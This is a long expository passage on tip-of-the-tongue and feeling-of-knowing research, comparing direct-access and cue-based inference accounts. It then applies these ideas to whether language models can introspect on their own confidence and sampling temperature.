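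Pournaghdali and colleagues then asked whether a TOT also affects how well people can judge their own recognition. After each failed recall, participants saw a name that was correct half the time. They said whether it was right and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. In the experiment with photographs of faces, their average confidence was 3.08 after a TOT and 1.48 without one. In a second experiment, with 400 general-knowledge questions, the averages were 2.90 and 1.76.

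These differences could simply mean that people who have just reported a TOT feel committed to having known the answer. The researchers therefore also used a statistical model to estimate how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model estimated the strength of each TOT as well, because participants had only reported whether they were having one. Confidence distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance when the TOT was weakest, and did so better as the TOT became stronger.

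This result fits direct access, because a partly active name should be easier to check against the one on the screen. But it would also be likely if TOTs came from other cues. When someone has never learned a name, every answer is a guess, so their confidence doesn't predict whether they are right. Anything that makes TOTs more common for names people have learned would therefore also make confidence more informative after a TOT.

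### Being right without direct access

A feeling can be accurate without coming from the target. Nelson and colleagues describe someone who can't recall the capital of Australia but remembers a geography class in which everyone learned the capitals of major countries. That memory gives the person good reason to expect to recognise the name "Canberra", even though it doesn't contain the name.

Related knowledge alone isn't enough to produce the feeling of knowing a word. Someone who can't recall the name of Abraham Lincoln's assassin may remember that he shot Lincoln in Ford's Theatre and broke his leg jumping to the stage, and may feel sure they know the name. The same memories wouldn't make anyone feel that they knew his shoe size. The stored name could explain the difference, but so could knowing that history lessons teach assassins' names and not their shoe sizes.

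If people could detect an answer in their own memory, they should be able to predict their performance better than someone who knows only how other people did. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, tested this with 168 students. They ranked the questions each student had missed in three ways: by the student's own feeling of knowing, by the average feeling of knowing of other people who had missed the question, and by the share of other people who had recalled the answer. They then gave the students a further test, such as recognition or relearning, and calculated how well each ranking predicted the results. Their correlation, G, can be converted into the probability V that the higher-ranked of two questions also comes out higher on the test:

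V = 0.5 × G + 0.5

| Basis of the prediction | G | V |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other people who recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

The students' own feelings predicted their results better than other people's feelings did, so those feelings drew on something personal. But the share of other people who had recalled the answer predicted the students' results even better. This was clearest on the recognition tests, and inconsistent judgements did not explain it, because students mostly gave the same rankings when asked again. The monitor may be noisy, as a supporter of direct access could argue, but then the accuracy of the feeling is no reason to prefer direct access to inference from good cues.

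*Feelings and judgments of knowing* (2000) defends the direct-access view against Koriat, who traced some feelings of knowing to partial information that is active in memory but not fully conscious. The paper accepts that people may use such information but calls his rejection of direct access premature, because there may also be a genuine state of knowing.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as direct access. Suppose "s" comes to mind because "sextant" is partly active, and the person feels close to the word because a letter has come to mind. Nelson and colleagues class this as direct access, since the letter comes from the target. But if the person is relying only on the fact that a letter came to mind, a wrong letter should strengthen the feeling just as much, whereas only correct letters should strengthen a feeling that depends on the target itself.

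## Inference: the feeling as a judgement from cues

On the inferential view, a wrong letter such as "m" can make someone feel surer that they know "sextant", because they can't check the letter against a word they haven't found. They know only that something came to mind, and usually without noticing, they take this as a sign that the word is in memory.

Researchers who hold this view have concentrated on two cues, accessibility and cue familiarity. Accessibility is how much comes to mind during the search and how easily. Cue familiarity is how familiar the question itself seems, whether it is a definition, a face or one word of a pair. Most of their experiments measured the feeling of knowing and far fewer measured TOTs, so the evidence about TOTs is thinner.

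### Counting letters, right or wrong

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares Hart's memory monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it. He argues that memory has no such directory. People find out whether they know a word by trying to recall it, and even a failed search turns up fragments of the word, facts about it and associations with the question. In his accessibility model, the feeling of knowing depends on how much of this material comes to mind and how easily. People expect later searches to go like the present one: "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow."

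An earlier experiment could not test this properly. In 1973 Blake had people memorise three-letter strings and then report three letters, guessing if necessary. They felt they would recognise the string in 73% of cases where two of their letters were right, but in only 32% of cases where none were. Since everyone had reported three letters, the result shows only that the feeling is more common when more of the letters are correct. Koriat objects that this explains very little, because it leaves open how people could tell which of their letters were correct.

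He therefore let people report as many or as few letters as they liked. Thirty students at the University of Haifa saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds naming ink colours, which made it hard to rehearse the letters, and then reported what they remembered. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all the points for that string if any letter was wrong. They then rated their chance of picking the string out of a list of eight, from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it.

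| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

Koriat then compared reports with the same number of correct letters. Those with more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. Two students each reported four letters that were all wrong, and their feeling of knowing averaged 90. Both had given the string from the previous trial.

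Ratings were slightly higher when the letters were correct. When students reported four letters, their average rating was 89 if all four were right and 82 if some were wrong. A supporter of direct access could attribute that gap to the stored string. Koriat thinks it comes from speed. In a second experiment, with 24 students and strings of five letters, accurate reports came faster than inaccurate ones, and students felt surer after a fast report than after a slow one with the same number of letters (43 against 39). Under either explanation, the gap is small compared with the effect of reporting more letters.

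Koriat warns that the task was artificial and that he observed how many letters people reported but did not control it. The students were also rating a meaningless string, such as TLBN, that they had seen half a minute earlier, and people don't have TOTs for strings like that.

### Why the feeling is usually right

Koriat argues that the feeling predicts recognition, even though wrong letters strengthen it, because most of what comes to mind is correct. In his first experiment, 89% of the reported letters were right.

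The arithmetic is simple. Let C be the number of correct letters in a report, W the number of wrong ones, and T the total, so that T = C + W. The variance of a quantity (Var) measures how much it changes from one report to the next, and the covariance of two quantities (Cov) measures how far they rise and fall together. It follows that

Cov(T, C) = Var(C) + Cov(C, W)

Cov(T, W) = Var(W) + Cov(C, W)

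In the experiment, Var(C) averaged 1.08 and Var(W) 0.33. When a student reported more correct letters for a string, they tended to report fewer wrong ones. The correlation across each student's own reports averaged −0.51, which makes Cov(C, W) about −0.30. The total number of letters therefore covaried with the number of correct letters (1.08 − 0.30 = 0.78) and hardly at all with the number of wrong ones (0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03). This means a student who only counts letters can track how many are correct without knowing which ones they are.

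This also explains why students with better memories judged their own memory more accurately. For the 16 who recognised the most strings, the correlation between feeling and recognition averaged 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the other 14. Koriat's explanation is that the same rule worked better for the first group because more of what came to their minds was correct, not because they had a better monitor.

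The model makes a prediction that direct access does not obviously share. Where most of what comes to mind is wrong, the feeling should stop being accurate. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with 95 general-knowledge questions, many of which he chose because they mislead people. Thirty-six students tried to answer each question, rated their chance of picking the answer from four options, and later took that test. Koriat scored each question in two ways:

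accessibility = people who gave any answer / people asked

output-bound accuracy = people who gave the correct answer / people who gave any answer

Suppose 30 of the 36 students name a capital for Australia, and 27 of them write "Sydney" while three write "Canberra". The question's accessibility is 83%, but its output-bound accuracy is 10%.

The feeling of knowing rose with accessibility, whether or not people could later recognise the answer. A stronger feeling went with better recognition on questions that mostly drew correct answers, but this link disappeared or reversed on questions that mostly drew wrong ones. Koriat had found a similar reversal in 1976, when English speakers matched English words to words from unrelated languages. Their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on items that most people got right, but a poor one on items that most got wrong.

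Part of the 1995 analysis covers only people who had given no answer. For these people, Koriat has to assume that a question which makes others think of "Sydney" still brings some half-formed clue to mind. That is plausible, but he did not observe the clues. A supporter of direct access can also reply that "Sydney" is in memory too and causes the feeling. This preserves the idea that a stored word causes the feeling, but the feeling would then no longer indicate whether the person knows the answer.

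Koriat also objects to how researchers usually collect these judgements. If someone is asked to name the small principality between France and Spain and answers correctly, the experimenter moves on. If they answer "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks whether they would recognise the correct answer. That question is a cue that their answer was wrong, so a person who had hesitated between Liechtenstein and Andorra can work out that it must be Andorra, and will rightly feel very sure.

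### A familiar question

A definition can seem familiar before anything else comes to mind. Someone who sails may see the words "sailors", "star" and "horizon" and feel at once that they know the answer. People usually know more about topics they have met often, so familiarity with the question is a reasonable guide to whether they know the answer, though it doesn't show that the answer is in memory.

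To test whether familiarity produces the feeling, researchers have to change the cue's familiarity without changing memory for the answer. In 1992 Schwartz and Metcalfe did this with word pairs, in which the first word was the cue for the second, the target. They made some cues more familiar by having people rate them in an earlier task, and separately made some targets easier to remember by having people generate them instead of reading them. Familiar cues raised the feeling of knowing without improving memory for the targets, while generating targets improved memory without raising the feeling. Koriat lists several other experiments in which earlier exposure to the cue strengthened the feeling and earlier exposure to the target did not.

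Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim used a neater design in 1993. People studied two lists of word pairs, and the researchers varied which words came back in the second list. In the usual notation, A and C are cues and B and D are targets. With some invented pairs, the three main conditions look like this:

| Condition | First list | Second list | Times the tested cue appeared | Memory for its target |
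|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B A-B | river–candle | river–candle | Twice | Best, because the same pair appeared twice |
| A-B A-D | river–candle | river–hammer | Twice | Worse, because two targets compete |
| A-B C-D | river–candle | pillow–hammer | Once | Worse than A-B A-B, because the pair appeared only once |

If the feeling came from the target, it should be strongest for A-B A-B and no stronger for A-B A-D than for A-B C-D. If it came from the familiarity of the cue, it should be about equally strong for A-B A-B and A-B A-D, because "river" appeared twice in both, and weaker for A-B C-D. The feeling-of-knowing judgements matched the second prediction.

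The TOT results supported the same conclusion. Repeating a cue led to more TOTs, even where it did not help people recall the target. This finding matters more for the present question than the feeling-of-knowing results do. But a TOT for "candle" in this experiment is unusual, because the person knows the word and could say it at any moment, and has forgotten only that it was paired with "river".

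The A-B A-D condition also doesn't fully isolate familiarity. Someone looking for "candle" after studying both lists may think of "hammer", or part of it, and on Koriat's model this would also raise the feeling. The result counts against a feeling that depends only on the target, but it doesn't show whether the feeling rose because of familiarity or because of what came to mind.

Koriat and Lieblich found in 1977 that some definitions produced TOTs in many people, while others rarely did. How strongly a definition produced the feeling was largely independent of how well it led people to the word. If the feeling simply registered whether the word was in memory, the two should have been much more closely related.

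Lee, Pournaghdali and Schwartz (2023), in *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces*, say that no one had published new data on cues and TOTs for over 25 years. They showed 429 students photographs of 396 celebrities, some clear and some with visual noise added, and asked for each person's last name. When students couldn't recall it, they reported a TOT for 22.7% of the clearest photographs and 19.7% of the noisiest. They then chose between two names, and were right about 80% of the time after a TOT and 58% without one. The clarity of the photograph made no difference to either figure.

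Lee and colleagues conclude that features of the cue affect TOTs. But the clearer photographs also improved recall, from 18.2% to 20.8%, and direct access can explain both effects. A clearer face could send more activation to the name, which would turn some blanks into TOTs and some TOTs into successful recall. The flat recognition scores count against this explanation, since a more active name should be easier to recognize. They don't rule it out, because the clearer photographs helped students recall some of the easier names, which removed those names from the recognition test.

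The best evidence against cue familiarity comes from Oliver, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Neither Cue Familiarity nor Semantic Cues Increase the Likelihood…*. They tested people twice on the same words. If familiar cues cause TOTs, a TOT should be more likely to recur when people see the same definition again than when they see a new one, but it was equally likely in both cases. In a second experiment, TOTs for famous people's names recurred even when one test used a picture and the other a description. In a third, adding a picture to the description on the first test did not change how often TOTs recurred.

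Oliver and colleagues conclude that people in a TOT have reached the word's lemma but can't get from there to its sound. Their results make it hard to believe that people have repeated TOTs because they recognise the wording of a question, but are less of a problem for the inference account in general. Two differently worded definitions of "sextant" still have the same subject, so both will seem familiar to someone who sails and bring the same things to mind. The experiments also concern why a TOT comes back, and the cause may differ from what produced it the first time.

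### Questions with no answer

Mercury has no moon, so nobody has the name of its moon in memory. If people can still have a TOT for that name, the feeling does not require a stored answer. In 1998 Schwartz mixed unanswerable questions with ordinary general-knowledge questions, and people sometimes reported TOTs for the unanswerable ones. He called these illusory TOTs.

An illusory TOT is easy to explain as an inference. The question is about a familiar planet and is phrased as if it had an answer, and names such as "Titan" or "Phobos" may come to mind. Direct access faces the same difficulty here as with a negative TOT, but in a more serious form. A supporter can again reply that the person was looking for some other word, perhaps "Phobos", and mistook it for the answer. But the person would then feel close to a word that they know belongs to a different planet, or would know if it came to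 mind.

Illusory TOTs show that cues can be enough to produce the feeling, but not how ordinary TOTs arise. The feeling might respond both to familiar questions and to partly active words, just as a smoke alarm can respond both to someone making toast and to a fire.

### Believing a wrong first letter

Brown and McNeill treated correct first letters as a sign that people in a TOT had partial access to the missing word. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, asked whether people in a TOT know more about the word or only report more.

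College students tried to answer 80 general-knowledge questions with one-word answers. When they failed, they said whether they were in a TOT and gave any partial information they could about the answer, such as its first letter, its number of syllables or what it sounded like. According to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*, in one experiment they offered such information five times as often during a TOT as when they were not in one, but it was no more likely to be right.

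Older studies had mostly found an advantage for TOTs, and part of the disagreement comes from what researchers divide by. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people fail to recall 100 words with a TOT and another 100 without one:

| | With a TOT | Without a TOT |
|---|---|---|
| Words not recalled | 100 | 100 |
| First letters offered | 50 | 10 |
| First letters correct | 10 | 2 |
| Correct, out of all words not recalled | 10% | 2% |
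| Correct, out of letters offered | 20% | 20% |

The same answers can make people in a TOT look five times as accurate or no more accurate, depending on what the number of correct answers is divided by. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* explains that most earlier studies divided it by the number of all the words, whereas Huebert and colleagues divided it by the number of answers people gave, which is the output-bound accuracy that Koriat had calculated for his questions.

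Both calculations can mislead. Dividing by all the words rewards guessing, because someone who offers five times as many letters will be right more often by luck. Dividing by the letters offered can hide knowledge, because people normally give their best answers first. Someone who offers five times as many letters should therefore become less accurate, and if they don't, they may well know more.

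Making everyone guess avoids the problem, since each failure then yields exactly one letter and the two percentages are the same. When Huebert and colleagues required a guess, people in a TOT often said they knew the first letter even though their guess was wrong. Scientific American reports that, averaged across several experiments, first-letter guesses were right about 11% of the time in a TOT and 8% otherwise. Yet people believed their guess was right 58% of the time in a TOT and 7% otherwise. In another experiment, people had the same kind of illusion about a detail of the context in which they had met the word.

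This 11% is not directly comparable with Brown and McNeill's 57%, so the lower figure does not refute the older result. The 57% covers only positive TOTs, and Brown and McNeill scored each guess against whichever word the student had wanted. The 11% covers TOTs in general, and a guess counts as right only if it matches the correct answer. If the answer is Meade, someone who says "G" because they are thinking of General Grant is right by the first method and wrong by the second. The first method probably overstates the accuracy of people in a TOT, because they can settle on a word that fits their guess, and the second probably understates it.

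Results depend heavily on which TOTs are included, because partial information was much more accurate for some of the kinds of TOT that Koriat and Lieblich distinguished than for others. The questions also differed between studies. Brown and McNeill tested rare words in 1966, and Huebert and colleagues tested general knowledge in 2023. It is therefore more useful to compare failures with a TOT to failures without one within each study. Brown and McNeill had no such comparison, and in Huebert and colleagues' data the difference is three percentage points.

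Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel sure because they have consciously retrieved part of the word. It counts less against the idea that the word is active unconsciously. Yaniv and Meyer's participants responded faster to words they had failed to recall, without being asked for any letters. People also know more in a TOT than the letters they give suggest. In earlier research that Scientific American describes, they picked the right answer from several options 55% of the time after a TOT and 42% of the time otherwise.

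The experiments also leave the direction of cause and effect uncertain, which matters for Koriat's model as much as for direct access. People in a TOT report more letters, and Koriat would say that the letters produce the feeling. Cleary suggests instead that the feeling arises because the question seems familiar, and that the person then searches harder and more readily offers whatever comes to mind, perhaps including letters that many words begin with. In an earlier study by Cleary and Claxton, described by Lee and colleagues, people in a TOT judged that an answer they couldn't recall had appeared earlier in a larger or clearer font, regardless of how it had looked or whether they had seen it at all. The feeling may similarly make people more confident that a letter is correct.

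### The doctrine of concordance

In 1989 Endel Tulving attacked what he called the doctrine of concordance, the assumption that what people know, how they behave and what they experience generally agree. He thought most memory researchers made this assumption without noticing. If it were true, a researcher who understood how people retrieve words would also understand the experience that goes with it, and would have no reason to study TOTs except as a sign of the retrieval process.

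His counterexamples were cases in which the three do not occur together. People with amnesia can show by their behaviour that they have retained something from an earlier event, yet have no experience of remembering it. Schwartz and Cleary add the case of a person with a brain injury who could recall events from their life without feeling that the events had happened to them.

Tulving showed that experience and retrieval do not always occur together, but he did not explain why. In his 1999 review of research on TOTs, Schwartz proposed, with Tulving's written approval, that one process may retrieve the word while another produces the feeling. The word and the feeling would usually occur together, because the same circumstances tend to trigger both processes, but either could occur alone.

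In their 2025 restatement, Schwartz and Cleary argue that the doctrine still shapes research on memory, even among people who study conscious experience. One example is people's confidence in answers they have already given. Several influential models treat this confidence as a measure of how strong the memory is, and anything else that affects it as bias. Yet Fiechter and Kornell found that repeating a question made people more confident in their answers without improving the answers. Schwartz and Cleary would count the repetition, like the memory, as a cause of the confidence rather than as bias.

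A similar split appears between how well people learn and how well they think they have learned. Kornell and Bjork had people study paintings by various artists. People learned to recognise an artist's style better when paintings by different artists were mixed together, but believed they had learned better when each artist's paintings came in a block.

Schwartz and Cleary want researchers to find out case by case whether experience and process agree. This is sensible, but it limits what the doctrine's failure can prove about TOTs. Evidence that familiar cues change the feeling without changing recall refutes the claim that one process explains both. It doesn't rule out a contribution from a partly active word. Schwartz himself judged in 1999 that the data supported both direct access and inference.

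Opinion has since moved further towards inference, at least among researchers who study metacognition (people's knowledge of their own mental processes). Cleary and Schwartz now describe a consensus that the processes behind TOTs accompany retrieval but are not directly caused by it. This describes their own field better than TOT research as a whole, because researchers who study speech production still mostly treat a TOT as a failure to get from a word to its sound, as Oliver and colleagues do. The disagreement is partly a difference of subject, since speech researchers want to explain the missing word and metacognition researchers want to explain the feeling. The recent evidence for inference also comes from a small group of researchers, including Cleary, who co-wrote the study of first letters, and Schwartz, who co-wrote the study of blurred faces.

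There is strong evidence that people rely on cues for the feeling of knowing, because when researchers changed the cues, the feeling changed too. The same kind of evidence exists for TOTs, but there is less of it and the effects are often small. None of this evidence rules out that the missing word also contributes.

### An inference from inside the search

On the inferential view, people judge that they are in a TOT state from cues that arise during their own search for the word, and no one else has those cues unless the person reports them. Someone watching a person try to recall "sextant" may see them frown and look at the ceiling, but doesn't know that the word "secant" has just come to mind, how quickly it came, or that the definition seemed familiar. This view therefore differs from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often explain their own behaviour with theories any onlooker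 could apply.

Koriat writes that people have no privileged access to their memory beyond what they can retrieve from it. He means that they can't consult the stored word directly, only what their search for it retrieves. They may still have privileged access in another sense, because only they have the results of that search, which give them a basis for judgement that an outside observer lacks. So even if a person is wrong to think they sense the word itself, they could still know something about their own mind that others don't.

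An observer can sometimes predict the feeling. Koriat calculated the accessibility of his questions from a whole group's answers, and he could use it to predict which questions would make people feel that they knew the answer. Someone with those figures could guess how sure a new student will feel about Australia's capital without knowing anything about that student. The student doesn't have the figures and reaches the feeling by searching memory.

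The cues may even be inferences themselves. Cleary and colleagues have proposed that when something in view matches enough of what is in memory, attention turns inward and the person starts to search, often looking away. On this account, the person notices that they are searching and that nothing has come, and experiences this as familiarity, without ever sensing the match directly. Only they can notice the search, though an observer could see their eyes move. Supporters of the proposal still treat it as a hypothesis, but if it is right, someone whose TOT comes from a familiar definition is two inferential steps away from the stored word.

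## What internal access means for a language model

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state for "sextant" has information that an onlooker lacks, whether it is the stored word or only cues from their own search. Whether a language model has a similar advantage when it writes about itself depends on what a true self-report can be based on, and on how much of the model's earlier computation is still available when it writes the report.

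### Four ways to be right about being unsure

Suppose a user asks a model when a small Danish town got its railway station, and the model answers "1874". The user asks how sure it was, and it replies, "I was unsure of that answer." This report is true, because just before writing the year the model gave 1874 only a slightly higher probability than several other years. The model could still have produced the report in four different ways.

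The model might be reading the state it reports on. In that case, its activations from just before the answer reflect that several years were almost equally likely, and the report depends on those activations. If one year had stood out, the model would have reported being sure.

The model might instead infer its uncertainty from by-products of the computation, such as how familiar the town's name was. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions a case study in which the mechanism for recognizing an entity seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A report based on familiarity would usually be right, but would be wrong for a famous town whose station date the model had never learned.

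The model might instead reconstruct the report from the visible text. The question is obscure, the answer is just a year, and language models often get such dates wrong. Any reader who knows this could have written the same report.

Finally, the reply might be a stored self-description. If post-training taught the model to express doubt about obscure dates, it would do so even when it had given one year a probability of 99%.

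| Basis of the report | What would change the report | Is it an inference? | Does an outside reader have the same basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the state | A different spread of probabilities | No | No |
| Inference from by-products | A more familiar town name | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction | Different visible text | Yes | Yes |
| Stored self-description | Different training | No | Only after seeing how the model behaves elsewhere |

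The experiment with condos and refrigerators may be an example of stored self-description. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the extra training could have given the models stored facts about their own preferences, which the models could later have retrieved without monitoring any decision. An observer could have estimated those preferences from many of the models' choices, though not from a single conversation.

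The inferential view of TOTs matches inference from by-products, because Koriat's and Metcalfe's cues (letters that come to mind, a question that seems familiar) are facts about the person's own mental processing. Reconstruction matches the kind of self-explanation Nisbett and Wilson described.

Whether a report is an inference is therefore a different question from whether its basis is internal. Even if researchers showed that a model infers how sure it was, the model could still have evidence that its user lacks.

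### What later tokens can draw on

Language models pass information between tokens through attention. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. For the current token, it also computes a query vector and compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens. It then combines those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys best match the query. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that systems store the keys and values in a "KV cache" so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

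The states that produced an earlier token do not change as the conversation continues. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this formally from the fact that a token's states can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When the user asks how sure the model was, the keys and values from just before "1874" are still there, unchanged.

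Each layer can draw only on the keys and values stored for that same layer. Whatever the model worked out in its last few layers before writing "1874" can therefore reach only the last few layers of a later pass, which leaves few layers to process it further.

Stored states can contain information that the text lacks. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarise a block of their own reasoning and then continue with the block hidden. The researchers kept the wording of the summaries the same and compared two sets of stored states. The model computed the first set while it could still attend to the full block, and the researchers recomputed the second set without the block. Performance was 15 percentage points lower with the recomputed states.

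In an ordinary conversation nothing is hidden in this way, and the same model will compute the same states again from the same text. But a new conversation keeps only the text that someone copies from the old one. If the user writes "Yesterday you told me 1874. Were you sure?", the model can't read yesterday's states. It could still reasonably infer how sure it was, because the town's name will be about as unfamiliar today as it was yesterday.

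Researchers can test whether a report uses stored states by changing the states without changing the text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this by adding a pattern of activations representing a concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removing the pattern before asking the model about it. The text was the same with and without the pattern, so any difference in the answers must come from the stored states.

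### How one model rates its own answers

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) traced a report much like "I was unsure of that answer" through Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave Gemma trivia questions and the short answers it had written earlier, and asked how confident it was in each answer. The answers contained no words such as "maybe" that could have revealed its uncertainty.

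The researchers concentrated on the line break just after the answer, which Gemma processes before it reaches the request for a rating. In one experiment, they took a question Gemma had answered with high confidence and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question it had answered with low confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised its confidence.

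In another experiment, they blocked attention from the token at which Gemma produces its rating. Cutting that token off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token did. Cutting it off from the line break changed up to 21%.

These results count against the idea that Gemma produces its rating by reprocessing the question and answer when asked for one, and against the idea that the rating comes from a fixed self-description. But they don't show that the rating is based on how evenly Gemma had spread its probabilities. Changing the activations from which Gemma had produced the answer did not change the rating. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

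Kumaran and colleagues conclude that, just after finishing an answer, Gemma evaluates how well it fits the question and draws on this evaluation later. If so, when Gemma reports "I was unsure", it would be reading the evaluation but only inferring the state that produced the answer. Another well-informed model might do equally well by reading the question and answer and judging the fit itself. The researchers leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

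### Why this word and not another

Random sampling limits what a true explanation of a single word can contain. Suppose each year is one token and the model considers only three of them. The formula for turning scores into probabilities then gives:

| Year | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 2.0 | 67% | 51% | 42% |
| 1871 | 1.5 | 24% | 31% | 33% |
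| 1869 | 1.0 | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the program draws 1871. The model's internal states explain why 1871 had a 31% chance. They don't explain why the program drew it instead of 1874, because that depended on a random number that never enters the model. If the user asks "Why 1871 and not 1874?", the true answer is that the model gave 1874 a slightly higher probability, but the random draw happened to produce 1871.

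The model is unlikely to answer like this. Once 1871 is in the text, the model takes it as input, and the natural way to continue is to justify it. The justification might correctly explain why 1871 scored as high as 1.5. But the same internal states would have led to 1874 if the random number had been different.

This matters less at low temperatures, where the program nearly always draws the highest-scoring token. It also matters less when many wordings would have expressed the same answer, because the user then usually wants to know about the answer and not about one word.

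The scores in the table are the same at every temperature, because the temperature is applied only after the last layer. The temperature therefore does not affect the activations of that pass, and it can affect later passes only through the tokens the program draws.

### The temperature dispute

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a modest definition of introspection by asking whether a model can tell what its own sampling temperature is. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

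Comșa and Shanahan first describe a self-report that fails as an example of internal access. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, and in the last one it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that it was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work.

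People have no sampling temperature, so a model can't answer questions about its own by imitating human introspection. When the researchers asked an older version of Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "HIGH".

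Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They don't claim that the model is usually right. They also note that their definition fits theories that say people learn about their own mental states in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a correct report with a causal link to the internal state it describes isn't necessarily introspection. If someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up, you can say correctly whether you have a fever, and there is a causal link from your body to your answer. But you haven't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

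They propose that a process is introspection only if it yields information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because, in principle, someone with the text and a copy of the model can recompute every activation. An exact copy would even produce the same report with the same amount of computation, so the definition works only if having a copy counts as special knowledge.

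Song and colleagues then tested four models from OpenAI and Google. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), sometimes specifying that it should be factual or "crazy". They tried 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with three runs each. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

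In a second study, they asked models to judge the temperature at which a sentence was written. The models judged either a sentence they had just written or a finished sentence, from the same model or a different one, shown with the request behind it. They used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above, so the two groups were well separated. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the models did no better at judging themselves than at judging other models.

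The models could have done better by comparing their stored scores with the tokens the program actually drew. If the drawn tokens often had low scores, a model could infer that the temperature was high. A reader who sees only the sentence doesn't have those scores. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, some Claude models seem to make a related comparison when they judge whether they meant to write a particular word.

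The study is weak evidence that models can't do this with temperature. One short sentence contains few words with serious alternatives, so even a perfect comparison would reveal little about the temperature. The prompt also told the models to judge their temperature "given the sentence you wrote", which encourages them to look at its style. But the study is good evidence against Comșa and Shanahan's example, because the models were going by the style of the sentence, which was a poor guide to temperature.

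### Stricter criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions, including these three. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the state it describes had been different. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, which excludes the temperature example.

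The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, is harder to test. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate activations that push it to write "love", it might reply, "I am thinking about love." The report is accurate and grounded, and the influence is internal. But the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because that is how people answer such questions, then written "love" because of the stimulation. Lindsey therefore requires the model to have registered something about its own state, such as that it contains a thought about love, before or while it writes the report. He says his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

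A model's reports can be accurate without being grounded, even when researchers train it to report on its internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports produced "causal bypass", in which the model's reports do not causally depend on the signal they describe. Altering the signal during training fixed the problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses similar alterations to check all four conditions. Because the researchers know where they altered the activations, they know what an accurate report would be.

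Other researchers define introspection in terms of facts about a model instead of its current state. Binder and colleagues propose that introspection requires a model to access facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. The forum post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* replies that a model might do this in ways that look quite unlike introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as reasoning about one's own policy, meaning how one would respond to various inputs, and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. Lindsey would call this self-modelling. A model can show self-knowledge by correctly predicting that it will answer "1874", without reporting how sure it is.

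Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The report must come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state. They add this requirement because everything a model does depends on its internal states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

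Their example is a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering very reliably without representing the activations as activations, just as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without representing it. Models may rely on something similar. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could sometimes detect that researchers had altered their activations even when they couldn't identify the concept the researchers had added.

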